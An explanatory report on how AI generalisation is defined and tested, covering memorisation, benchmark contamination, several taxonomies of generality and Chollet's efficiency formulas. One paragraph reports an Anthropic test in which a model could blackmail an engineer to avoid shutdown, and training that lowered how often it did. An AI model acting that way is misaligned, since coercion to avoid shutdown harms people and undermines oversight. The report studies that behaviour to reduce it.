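# Levels of generalisation in AI systems and how to test them

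## What does it mean for an AI system to generalise, and what are the three levels?

In machine learning, a system generalises when it applies what it learned from earlier cases to new ones. For example, a spam filter generalises when it catches a kind of junk mail that nobody was sending when it was trained. Beyond this, the word has no settled meaning. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) reviewed 449 papers on generalisation in language technology and found no real agreement on which kinds matter or how to test for them. They roughly define generalisation as the successful transfer of "representations, knowledge, and strategies from past experience to new experiences".

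An AI system that solves a new problem may have reused a pattern from similar problems, applied a principle it had learned, or changed itself earlier in a way that now lets it learn such problems faster. This division into three levels is a convenient summary of several published taxonomies, but the field has not agreed on it as a standard. To tell the three apart in a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, one first needs to know how such a model learns.

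### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of connected simple processing units. The strengths of the connections are numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights to improve the model's output. Developers train models in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, groups into pretraining and post-training.

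In pretraining the model works through an enormous body of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts each token from the ones before it. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets it out, the aim is to find the weights $\theta$ that maximise, on average over all the texts,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The model does well when it gave a high probability to the token that really came next. The quantities of text are hard to picture. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, pretrained an openly documented family of models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 33 trillion for the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Nobody can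 read through that much text to see whether a particular exam question is in it.

Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples, which in the usual supervised form pair an instruction with a good response. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead rewards the model's own successful attempts, so that training maximises the expected reward over its output. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), supervised fine-tuning mostly draws out and formats the base model's existing abilities. If that is right, much of what a finished model can carry over to new problems comes from pretraining, the stage outsiders usually know least about.

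Models also learn without any change to their weights. For example, a model given ten invented nouns and their plurals in its prompt may form the plural of an eleventh. This is called in-context learning, and what the model learns is lost with the prompt unless something saves it. The harness might do so. This is the software around a model that gives it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions.

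### What a held-out test measures

For decades researchers measured generalisation by randomly splitting a dataset, training a model on one part and scoring it on the held-out part. The test cases are then in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source as the training cases. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a good held-out score as a contract about average performance on future data from that same source. It does not guarantee performance on out-of-distribution cases, which come from a different source.

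Scores on GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tests, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 within a year. But Hupkes and colleagues describe a series of studies in which models with top scores on random splits failed on a new genre, on longer sequences or on a slightly different formulation of the same task.

In-distribution and out-of-distribution are crude labels, because a test case can differ from the training cases by a little or a lot. Applying what a system learned to a new task is called near transfer when the task shares much with the training task, and far transfer when it shares little. *The Generalization Spectrum* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a graded scale of this distance for programming problems. The scale starts with the training problem itself, followed by the same problem with a solution in C++ instead of Python,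 the same problem under a completely new story, a different problem from the same family of algorithms, and finally a recent problem with no deliberate connection to the training problem.

Even near transfer isn't guaranteed, in people or in machines. Thalmann and Schulz (2025), reviewing the psychology of generalisation, report that people who practise a working-memory task get much better at it but show no gain on very similar tasks they did not practise. For language models, how they receive information also seems to matter. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and the models often generalised more flexibly from the prompt. But *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models on artificial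 languages with exact grammars, found that fine-tuning did better in-distribution and the two methods did equally well out-of-distribution, so neither method is always better.

### Memorisation and contamination

A held-out test also assumes that the system has not seen the answers. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) points out that training on web text undermines this assumption, because larger training sets contain more test items and larger models can memorise more of them.

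Memorisation itself is awkward to define. The prominent definition, according to *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), is word-for-word reproduction of training text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object that a model can print the right answer to a sum without ever having seen that sum. They therefore count as memorised only the information about particular data that general knowledge does not already supply:

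$$H(X \mid \Theta) - H(X \mid \Theta, \hat{\Theta})$$

Here $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, $X$ is the training data, $\Theta$ is the true process behind the data and $\hat{\Theta}$ is the trained model. If a training text gives the value of $2^{100}$, the first term is close to zero because anyone who can do arithmetic can work the number out, so almost nothing can count as memorised. A stranger's telephone number cannot be worked out, so the first term is larger and more can count as memorised.

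Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, and found that they could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. There are 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, and each answer takes at most about 7.5 bits to record, so at that rate the whole table would fit into roughly 17,000 parameters. The smaller Olmo 3 model has seven billion parameters, so a model of that size could score perfectly on two-digit addition by memorising the answers, without being able to add.

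Memorisation can be a basis for generalisation rather than its opposite. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) first trained a small model to memorise 100 invented facts for each of several relations, with a meaningless symbol in place of a phrase like "is the mother of". They then fine-tuned it on 50 of those facts with one real wording of the question. Its accuracy under wordings it had never seen rose from 0.36 to 0.76.

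Contamination is the presence of test items, or close relatives of them, in a model's training data. The close relatives are harder to deal with. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched part of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data for what they call semantic duplicates, which are differently worded training items whose solution is enough to solve the test item. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test set from the programming contest site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

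Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the model had not trained on. Accuracy on a related benchmark stayed flat, but the model scored near chance there to begin with, which weakens the evidence against wider transfer. They call this pattern shallow generalisation. Recall alone cannot explain it, because accuracy also rose on items with no duplicate in the fine-tuning data, but the model did not seem to acquire a skill of much use outside the benchmark.

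### The three levels, worked through one sum

Take the sum 47 + 38. In base 10, the everyday system, the answer is 85.

*Pattern reuse* means solving a new case by retrieving or blending solutions to similar cases seen before. A system at this level may have stored the whole sum. More plausibly, it has stored fragments, such as that a number ending in 7 plus one ending in 8 gives a result ending in 5, and that a number in the forties plus one in the high thirties is about 85. Together, these fragments give the right answer, and they will keep doing so as long as new questions resemble those the system has seen.

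*Principle transfer* means applying a learned rule or method to cases that share the rule but not the surface features of the training cases. An example is adding the same digits in base 9, which has no digit 9 and where "10" means nine. Seven and eight make fifteen, which is one nine and six left over, so the right column is 6, with 1 to carry. Four, three and the carried 1 make 8. The answer is 86, so the remembered answer, 85, is wrong by one. The rule here is to subtract the base from any column total that reaches it and carry 1 to the next column. A system that has this rule in general form only needs to replace ten with nine.

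Base-9 addition is a counterfactual task, a familiar task with one rule changed so that the remembered answer is wrong. Wu and colleagues use this example in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, where they found that the leading models of 2023 generally did worse once the conditions changed. Some sums, such as 23 + 45 = 68, are the same in base 9 and base 10 because no column reaches nine, so a tester who used only these would learn nothing about carrying.

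*Self-modification* is a lasting change a system makes to its own weights, code, memory or learning procedure that alters how it handles or learns later tasks. Suppose a system needs forty worked examples before it can add reliably in its first unfamiliar number system. It then either writes a general routine for working out a base from examples, tests it and stores it where the harness will load it next time, or composes practice problems and retrains its own weights on them. Its next task is base 7 in invented symbols, and it now needs only five examples, while a copy that never made the change still needs forty. The unchanged copy is essential to the test because base 7 might simply be easier. Working out the carrying rule inside one prompt would not count if the system is the same afterwards.

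A higher level of generalisation is not necessarily better. Thalmann and Schulz describe people who start a new classification task with a simple rule and gradually shift, as examples repeat, to comparing each case with ones they remember. They note that neural networks tend to rely on similarity but also use rules. If a task never changes, remembering enough examples may be sufficient.

### Why equal scores can mislead

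The difference between learning the right rule and learning a shortcut matters most in situations nobody has tested. D'Amour and colleagues showed that the same training procedure can return many models with equally good held-out scores that behave very differently in use. In applications from medical imaging to language processing, changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets a training run's starting point, made performance diverge on stress tests. Because the procedure selects only for the held-out score, it cannot distinguish a model that has learned the right rule from one that has learned a shortcut that scores equally well.

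A recent example comes from a test by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that put a model in a fictional dilemma where, for instance, it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, which cut the rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens brought it to about 1%. However, training on examples so close to the test did not reduce misconduct in separate audits. Training on just 3 million tokens of quite different conversations, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice, worked as well on the test and better on a broader assessment.

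That fits the idea that the advice data taught a principle and the near-copies of the test taught a pattern, but it does not prove it. Claude had also rewritten the answers in the advice data to match Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without that step misconduct was 19%. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better answers rather than greater distance from the test.

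Earlier training can also determine what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of one base model on different documents. One set explained a taste for certain cheeses by a preference for affordable things, the other by pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same data about the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions, a difference that an observer could not have predicted from the fine-tuning data.

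A level describes how a system handles a given set of tasks, given its training history, rather than the system as a whole. The same model may recall two-digit sums but apply the carrying rule to twelve-digit ones, and adding a harness that keeps notes may make possible self-modification that the bare model could not do. *Does "generalization" generalize?*, a blog post by shash42, goes further and proposes treating generalisation as a continuous spectrum of how far a system can extrapolate from what it has seen. But how far a system extrapolates is separate from the method it uses, since a large enough store of patterns can let it extrapolate a long way, and a system that applies a real rule may do so only within a narrow field.

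The condition about training history matters because a model trained on a million base-9 sums could pass the base-9 test by reusing patterns, giving the same answers as a model that had worked from the rule. Telling the two apart requires looking at the training data, which outsiders cannot do for most leading models. Olmo 3's data is public, which allowed Spiesberger and colleagues to find that at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the model's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had reported scores on that benchmark and has since corrected the error.

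## Which taxonomies divide generality into levels, and how do they differ?

Some researchers grade generality by how unfamiliar a situation a system can cope with. Familiarity depends on what the system was trained on. For example, Olmo 3's training included logic puzzles that could look new to someone who saw only its test scores. Other researchers grade the kind of learning a system does, or how many tasks it can perform and how well. Because these schemes measure different things, a system can rank high on one and low on another.

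### Degrees of novelty

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, wanted researchers to stop treating skill at particular tasks as a measure of intelligence, and described four degrees of generalisation as part of that case:

- *Absence of generalisation.* The system faces no uncertainty. A noughts-and-crosses program that works through every possible game does not generalise, and neither does a sorting algorithm that someone has proved correct.
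- *Local generalisation*, or robustness. The system handles new cases from a familiar source, within one task or a well-defined set of tasks, after seeing plenty of examples. An image classifier does this when it tells cats from dogs in photographs it has not seen.
- *Broad generalisation*, or flexibility. The system handles a whole category of related tasks without further human help, including situations its creators could not have foreseen. A household robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would qualify.
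- *Extreme generalisation.* The system handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything it has met, across a wide range of fields. In 2019 Chollet's only examples were humans and possibly other intelligent species.

Chollet reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalisation over the tasks and fields that make up human experience, and concedes that this is general only in a limited sense. When he wrote this, he thought even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of broad generalisation.

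Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalisation, which covers situations the system has not encountered, from developer-aware generalisation, which covers situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. A situation can be new to a system but familiar to its developer. In the 1960s, Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests. The program had not seen the test items, but Evans knew what such items look like and had built a method for solving them into the code. In Chollet's view, the developer rather than the program solves the test in such cases.

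A problem that is completely new to a language model's developer may have appeared many times in the trillions of tokens the model was trained on. Developer-aware generalisation requires the problem to be new to both the model and the developer, so it rules out this case too. To confirm developer-aware generalisation, an outside tester would need to know both the training data and the kinds of task the developer was preparing the model for.

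The four degrees describe how widely a system's ability applies but don't specify how the system achieves it. Even a system at the lowest degree can use a general rule. A calculator programmed with a correct rule for addition in every base would pass any base-9 test, but for Chollet it does not generalise, because nothing about the task was uncertain. It would not show principle transfer either, since it never learned the rule.

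### Kinds of learning

Older hierarchies are based on what changes when a system learns. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson numbered the kinds of learning from 0 to III. In Learning 0 the response is fixed, as in a thermostat that turns on the heating at a set temperature and cannot change the setting. Learning I changes the response, for example when an animal learns which of two shapes brings food. Learning II changes how Learning I proceeds, because the learner has learned something about the kind of situation it is in. Learning III would change Learning II in the same way.

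*Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (Bateson, 1972) supports the idea of Learning II with several lines of experiment. In reversal learning, an animal learns to respond in one way to a signal X and in another way to a signal Y. Once it does so reliably, the experimenter swaps the meanings, waits until the animal has learned the new arrangement, and swaps them again. If the animal needs fewer and fewer trials, it has learned something about reversal itself. If it were only replacing each lesson with its opposite, later reversals would take as long as early ones. People who memorised successive lists of syllables also improved from session to session, although remembering the previous list didn't help with the next and probably interfered with it.

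The same reasoning applies to AI systems. In the base-7 example, the sign of self-modification was also learning a new task from fewer examples. Of the older schemes, Bateson's Learning II comes closest to this idea. However, Bateson's scheme doesn't separate pattern reuse from principle transfer, because Learning I covers both a memorised response and a learned rule.

Learning II can also do harm. Bateson describes animals that learned to tell an ellipse from a circle, after which the experimenter made the shapes more and more alike. When the animals could no longer tell the shapes apart, they showed signs of severe disturbance, whereas untrained animals given a signal with a random meaning did not. According to Bateson, the trained animals had learned to treat the laboratory as a place for telling things apart, and kept trying to do so when they could only guess.

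The case for Learning III is much weaker. Bateson applied the same test to it, so it requires becoming readier to replace deep habits, not just replacing one with another. His only evidence was reports from psychotherapy and religious conversion, and he openly called the account speculation.

Computer scientists faced a related question in the 1980s, when some programs that supposedly learned seemed only to get faster. *Learning at the Knowledge Level* (Dietterich, 1986) approached it using Allen Newell's proposal to describe a system by the goals and knowledge that would make its behaviour rational, without reference to its inner workings. In a later revision, *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Dietterich imagines giving a program unlimited computing time before it answers. The program has gained knowledge if its answers still change after some experience, but not if only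 its speed changes. This leads to three classes of learning system.

*Symbol level learning* improves performance without adding knowledge. A program called LEX solved integration problems in calculus and learned from its successes which step to try first on later problems. It became faster, but with unlimited time it could have solved all the same problems before it learned anything.

*Determined knowledge level learning* adds knowledge, and an observer can predict the results from what the system knew and what it was told. For example, a database with the rule that all men are mortal will answer that Homer is mortal once it receives the fact that Homer is a man.

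*Non-determined knowledge level learning* adds knowledge that goes beyond the evidence. Dietterich illustrates this with ID3, a program that learns to classify objects from examples. After one example, a small red square labelled "pretty", ID3 classifies everything as pretty. After a second, a large black square labelled "ugly", it classifies red things as pretty and black things as ugly. Size would have separated the two examples just as well, so the choice of colour was arbitrary. An observer can predict such choices only by looking inside the program, which is biased towards the smallest set of tests that fits the examples.

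ID3's two squares are a small example of what D'Amour and colleagues found in modern systems, where the data fit several rules and the training procedure settles on one. Dietterich's classes cannot show whether a system has a rule at all, because two programs that always behave alike contain the same knowledge by definition, even if one looks up its answers in a table and the other calculates them. Self-modification does not fit neatly into one class either. LEX made a lasting change to how it searched for solutions, yet on Dietterich's analysis it learned nothing new.

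Dietterich's analysis also shows that the class depends on where an observer draws the system's boundary. LEX as a whole only became faster, but the part that stored advice on which step to try did gain knowledge, because at first it could give no advice. The same problem arises with a language model and its harness. If the harness saves notes that improve later work, the combined system has changed but the model has not, so a claim that "the model" learned has to state whether that includes the harness.

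In *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, Rosenbloom (2023) defines three nested levels of intelligence to explain why existing definitions disagree. Immediate intelligence is the ability to choose the best action here and now, given one's goals, memories and sensations. Cumulative intelligence adds lifelong learning. Full-spectrum intelligence adds a long list of further capacities, including awareness, language, feelings, collaboration and generality (the ability to work on a broad range of goals). Rosenbloom admits that such a list is somewhat ad hoc.

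Rosenbloom also placed the language models of 2023 on this scale, leaving aside reinforcement learning and any other additions. They had immediate intelligence only for the goal of producing the most probable next word. They only approximated cumulative intelligence, because they stopped learning before they were put to use. They approximated general agents very well, and in some respects were broader than any individual person. Rosenbloom warned that additions might change the analysis considerably, so a current model that keeps notes between tasks could be placed differently.

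Cumulative intelligence requires a system to keep learning, but not to get better at learning. Someone who picks up new facts at the same slow rate for fifty years would have it. Rosenbloom considers machines that alter their own architecture separately, when discussing whether AI systems could design ever smarter successors.

### Breadth and performance

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Schemes for tracking progress towards AGI mostly grade systems by their results. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed Levels of AGI, a grid intended to give researchers and policymakers a common language for comparing models and assessing their risks. The grid has one column for narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and one for general systems, which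 do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

The rows grade performance. Level 0 is for things that are not AI, such as calculator software. An Emerging system matches or slightly beats an unskilled person. Competent, Expert and Exceptional systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. A system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to be given that rating in the general column. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI, although they considered leading language models already Competent at short essays and simple coding. They rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman in the narrow column.

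The first of the grid's six guiding principles is to define AGI by capabilities rather than processes, on the grounds that what a system can do is easier to measure and matters more for its effects on the world. This is reasonable for forecasting which jobs a system might take over, but it also means that two systems with the same results get the same rating, even if one has memorized its answers and the other works them out. According to a footnote, research into the inner workings of models may one day make it possible to measure processes.

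Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, which is a matter of degree. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later framework from Google DeepMind, likewise describes intelligence in the earlier scheme as "continuous, multidimensional". But the published grid can be criticised for making generality binary, because its only two columns are narrow and general. A system that can do a third of all cognitive tasks well is clearly more general than a chess program and less general than a person, yet anyone who uses the grid has to put it in one of those columns. Morris and colleagues also say they have not settled which tasks should count, or what share of them a system must master.

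Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, start from the same definition of generality but add grades between the two columns, ranging from AI agents that specialise in particular tasks to those that can move between different domains. Because they are concerned with governance, they consider generality together with the complexity of the goals an agent can pursue. An agent that ranks high on both can do more valuable work and might replace human labour in some fields. The grades still measure breadth, which a system could in principle gain just by storing patterns from more fields.

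*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also avoids a yes-or-no verdict, by giving each system a single score. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". It takes ten cognitive domains from a leading theory of human intelligence, tests them with adapted versions of tests for people, and gives each domain 10% of the total. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

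Two of the ten domains are directly relevant to the three levels. On-the-spot reasoning means solving new problems without relying exclusively on learned schemas, so it partly tests for more than pattern reuse. GPT-4 scored zero out of ten in this domain and GPT-5 scored seven. Both models scored zero in long-term memory storage, which means continually learning new information and keeping it. Self-modification would normally need this ability.

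The total score does not show this difference. Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, ten came from processing images and sound, where GPT-4 had scored zero, and ten from mathematics, reading and writing. A model could therefore double its score without getting better at retaining what it learns. Hendrycks and colleagues also publish the score for each domain, and they use these scores to point out how uneven the models are. For studying levels of generalisation, it makes sense to use the domain scores instead of the total.

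Burnell and colleagues go further and propose no overall levels or score. They list ten faculties, among them attention, learning, memory, reasoning and metacognition, which is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people that the system outperforms. They would compare the system with a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, a lower standard than the skilled adults in Levels of AGI. The resulting profile might show that a system outperforms 99% of people at reasoning and 20% at learning.

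Like the earlier grid, the profile records what a system can do, not how it does it. Burnell and colleagues also want to test the whole system, including its tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They accept the awkward consequence that a model will seem more intelligent in a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They report large gaps in existing tests of learning, the faculty that matters most for self-modification.

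In 2019, Chollet raised a more basic objection to large collections of tasks. If developers know the tasks in advance, they can prepare a system for each one, so even a test of fifty known skills measures only those skills. The later schemes partly address this problem. Morris and colleagues want a living benchmark, to which testers keep adding new tasks. Burnell and colleagues call for private test items and independent checks on the results. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the abilities to be tested and let testers choose the best tests available. These measures make it harder to prepare for particular test items, but a developer who knows that a test will cover verbal analogies, for example, can still train a model on a million other verbal analogies.

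Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the scheme used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that Levels of AGI, the AGI score and Chollet's measure of intelligence are three different quantities. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based purely on task performance, and it failed under all three schemes. One person selected and scored the definitions, so the exact ratings are weak evidence, but the schemes plainly measure different things.

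### Which schemes separate the three levels?

The table compares the eight schemes by what they use to divide systems and by whether they separate pattern reuse, principle transfer and self-modification.

| Scheme | Basis of the division | Separates pattern reuse from principle transfer? | Separates self-modification from both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet, degrees of generalisation | Novelty of the situation and range of tasks | No | No |
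| Bateson, Learning 0 to III | What the learning changes | No | Largely, as Learning II and III |
| Dietterich, three classes of learning system | Whether knowledge grows, and whether it predicts behaviour | No | No, it can fall into more than one class |
| Rosenbloom, nested levels of intelligence | Capacities added at each level | No | Partly, since cumulative intelligence requires continued learning |
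| Morris and colleagues, Levels of AGI | Human percentile, and narrow or general | No | No, learning new skills is one task among many |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, grades of generality | Range of tasks and domains | No | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, AGI score | Points in ten cognitive domains | Partly, through on-the-spot reasoning | Partly, through long-term memory storage |
| Burnell and colleagues, cognitive profile | Human percentile in ten faculties | No | Partly, through the learning faculty |

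None of the eight taxonomies has exactly these three levels. The mathematics benchmark OMEGA also divides generalisation into three types (exploratory, compositional and transformative), but these describe how test problems differ from training problems and require no lasting change in the system. The three levels in this report combine psychologists' distinction between comparing a new case with remembered ones and applying a rule, which Thalmann and Schulz review, with Bateson's idea of learning that changes later learning. They also include Chollet's condition that a test means little until the tester knows what the system and its developer had already seen.

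Combining them means that a single success can involve both self-modification and one of the other two levels. Pattern reuse and principle transfer are ways of solving the problem at hand, while self-modification is something a system did beforehand. One system might write itself a routine for working out number bases and then apply it as a principle. Another might save a thousand solved sums to its notes and later copy from them, which would be pattern reuse. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys ways of evaluating AI agents and groups improving performance and modifying behaviour under one heading, "learning and adaptation", so either system could score highly there.

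## What decides which level a system is on, and are the levels real divisions?

Suppose three systems get every question right on a test of base-9 addition. One worked out the carrying rule from twenty examples, another needed twenty thousand to reach the same rule, and the third looks up its answers in a table supplied by its developer. Someone who cares only about what a system can do would rate them equally. Someone who cares about how efficiently a system learned would rate the first highest, and someone who cares about its internal process would group only the first two together.

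### Capabilities and processes

Levels of AGI uses the first of these criteria, under the principle "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes". Morris and colleagues chose it partly for practical reasons and partly because transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, became very capable without learning as people do. A definition that required a brain-like process might exclude systems that can do everything people ask of them.

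This is a good reason to leave processes out of a definition of AGI. But pattern reuse and principle transfer are themselves processes, so anyone who wants to tell them apart has to infer from a system's answers how it produced them. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, calls this inference the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A system that reasons will answer correctly, but a correct answer doesn't show that the system reasoned, because it could have reached the answer another way.

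One of Roitblat's examples is the old puzzle of whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. A program could try every arrangement and find that none works. A mathematician might notice that each domino covers one square of each colour, but the missing corners are the same colour, so 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other remain and the dominoes can't cover them all. The same colouring argument settles the puzzle for a larger board, whereas the program would have to start its search again.

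Benchmarks give some evidence about the cause of a success, so Roitblat goes too far in concluding that they have no value for inferring it. A correct answer is evidence against every method that would have given a wrong one. For example, a model that gets base-9 sums with carries right cannot be reciting base-10 answers. But a correct answer doesn't help distinguish between methods that would all have produced it.

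### Models with the same score

A longer test from the same source doesn't remove this difficulty. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, show that even a perfect score on unlimited data leaves some of a language model's behaviour open. Their argument uses a standard measure of how far a model's predictions are from the true source of the text, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

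$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the true probability of a text $x$, and $q(x)$ is the probability the model gives it. If an opening never occurs in the source, every text that begins with it has $p(x)=0$ and adds nothing to the sum. Two models can therefore both have a divergence of zero, the best possible result, and continue that opening in completely different ways. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, because one cannot tell from the data which of the models one has.

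Reizinger and colleagues demonstrated the problem with strings of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s, such as *aaabbb*. These strings obey two rules: the numbers match, and no *a* comes after a *b*. They trained a transformer on such strings, then gave it openings that break the second rule, such as *abaa*, and checked whether it would still make the numbers match. It did so in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, while an untrained model never did. They also trained two other models with extra data on such openings, helpful for one and misleading for the other. All three trained models reached the same minimal test loss (the average error in predicting held-out strings), but they varied widely in how often they matched the numbers.

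The first model's test loss did not depend on whether it applied the matching rule to these openings. Reizinger and colleagues therefore attribute the 43.7% to inductive biases, the tendencies a model gets from its architecture and training method.

Few openings are strictly impossible in real text, but many are extremely rare, and nearly the same argument applies to them. Reizinger and colleagues start from an idealised model that can learn from examples in its prompt, and change only its answers to certain long prompts. These prompts become rarer as they get longer, so the altered model can be as close to the original as we like on average while still answering these prompts wrongly. This proves that such models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Experiments like those of D'Amour and colleagues provide the evidence that training does produce models with equal scores and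 different behaviour.

Two models with different weights can give identical answers to every possible prompt, yet further training on the same data might improve one much faster than the other. Claims about self-modification are about how a system learns later tasks, so a tester has to watch it learn them.

### Efficiency and Chollet's formulas

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, because developers can raise a system's skill as far as they like by adding built-in knowledge or training data. By this definition, a system is more intelligent if it reaches a given level of skill with less prior knowledge and less practice, with more weight given to tasks where practice leaves much of the solution undetermined.

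The formal version relies on algorithmic complexity. $H(s)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $s$ on a fixed kind of computer, and $H(s \mid r)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $s$ when it has $r$ to work from. Generalisation difficulty is then

$$GD_{IS,T,C}^{\theta} = \frac{H(Sol_T^{\theta} \mid TrainSol_{T,C}^{opt},\, IS_{t=0})}{H(Sol_T^{\theta})}$$

- $IS$ is the learning system, and $IS_{t=0}$ is the system as it was before practice, including its method of learning.
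- $T$ is the task, and $\theta$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it.
- $C$ is the curriculum, meaning the sequence of practice situations, responses and feedback.
- $Sol_T^{\theta}$ is the shortest program that reaches skill $\theta$ in the final evaluation.
- $TrainSol_{T,C}^{opt}$ is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice situations.

The difficulty lies between 0 and 1. Chollet describes it as the share of the solution explained by the simplest program that fits the practice cases, but his formula gives the share left unexplained. If that program also passes the evaluation, the difficulty is zero.

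Two more quantities measure what the system had to work with. Priors are the share of the solution already present in the system at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it received, added up over the steps $t$ of the curriculum:

$$P_{IS,T}^{\theta} = \frac{H(Sol_T^{\theta}) - H(Sol_T^{\theta}\mid IS_{t=0})}{H(Sol_T^{\theta})}$$

$$E_{IS,T,C}^{\theta} = \frac{1}{H(Sol_T^{\theta})}\sum_t \left[H(Sol_T^{\theta}\mid IS_t) - H(Sol_T^{\theta}\mid IS_t, data_t)\right]$$

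Here $IS_t$ is the system at step $t$ and $data_t$ is what it receives at that step. The intelligence of the system over a chosen range of tasks, the scope, is

$$I = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C} p(C)\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right]$$

where $\mathrm{Avg}$ is the average over tasks, $\theta_T$ is the required skill at task $T$, and $\omega_T$ is the value that the person measuring places on reaching it. The sum runs over the curricula $C$ that bring the system up to that skill, and $p(C)$ is the probability of each one. $GD$, $P$ and $E$ are the three quantities above, for that task and curriculum.

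Take base-9 addition again, with invented numbers. The shortest program that adds well enough is 1,000 bits long. Two learners start with knowledge that supplies 200 of these bits, so $P = 0.2$ for both. The practice sums supply another 400 bits. The remaining 400 have to come from going beyond the practice, so $GD = 0.4$. A fast learner takes in each sum at first sight, which makes $E = 0.4$. A slow learner has to see the same sums again and again, and information that it has failed to absorb counts each time, so its $E$ rises to 1.4. If both always reach the required skill, and $\omega_T$ and $\theta_T$ are 1, the scores are

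$$\frac{0.4}{0.2+0.4}\approx 0.67 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.4}{0.2+1.4}=0.25$$

A third system, which came with the finished program built in, adds just as well as the others but scores 0 because its generalisation difficulty is 0.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for real tasks. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, but some of those may run forever, and no general method can tell which. A working program therefore gives only an upper limit on $H$. Chollet asks only for a computable approximation, and recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, because measuring all of that knowledge would be impractical. This is a serious restriction for language models, which start any new task with whatever they learned from trillions of tokens.

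*Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) offers a more modest substitute in a family of artificial tasks built from combinations of rules. The tester sets the difficulty by choosing how many rules, and which ones, to hold out of training. The tester can then measure generalisation, but only within this family of tasks.

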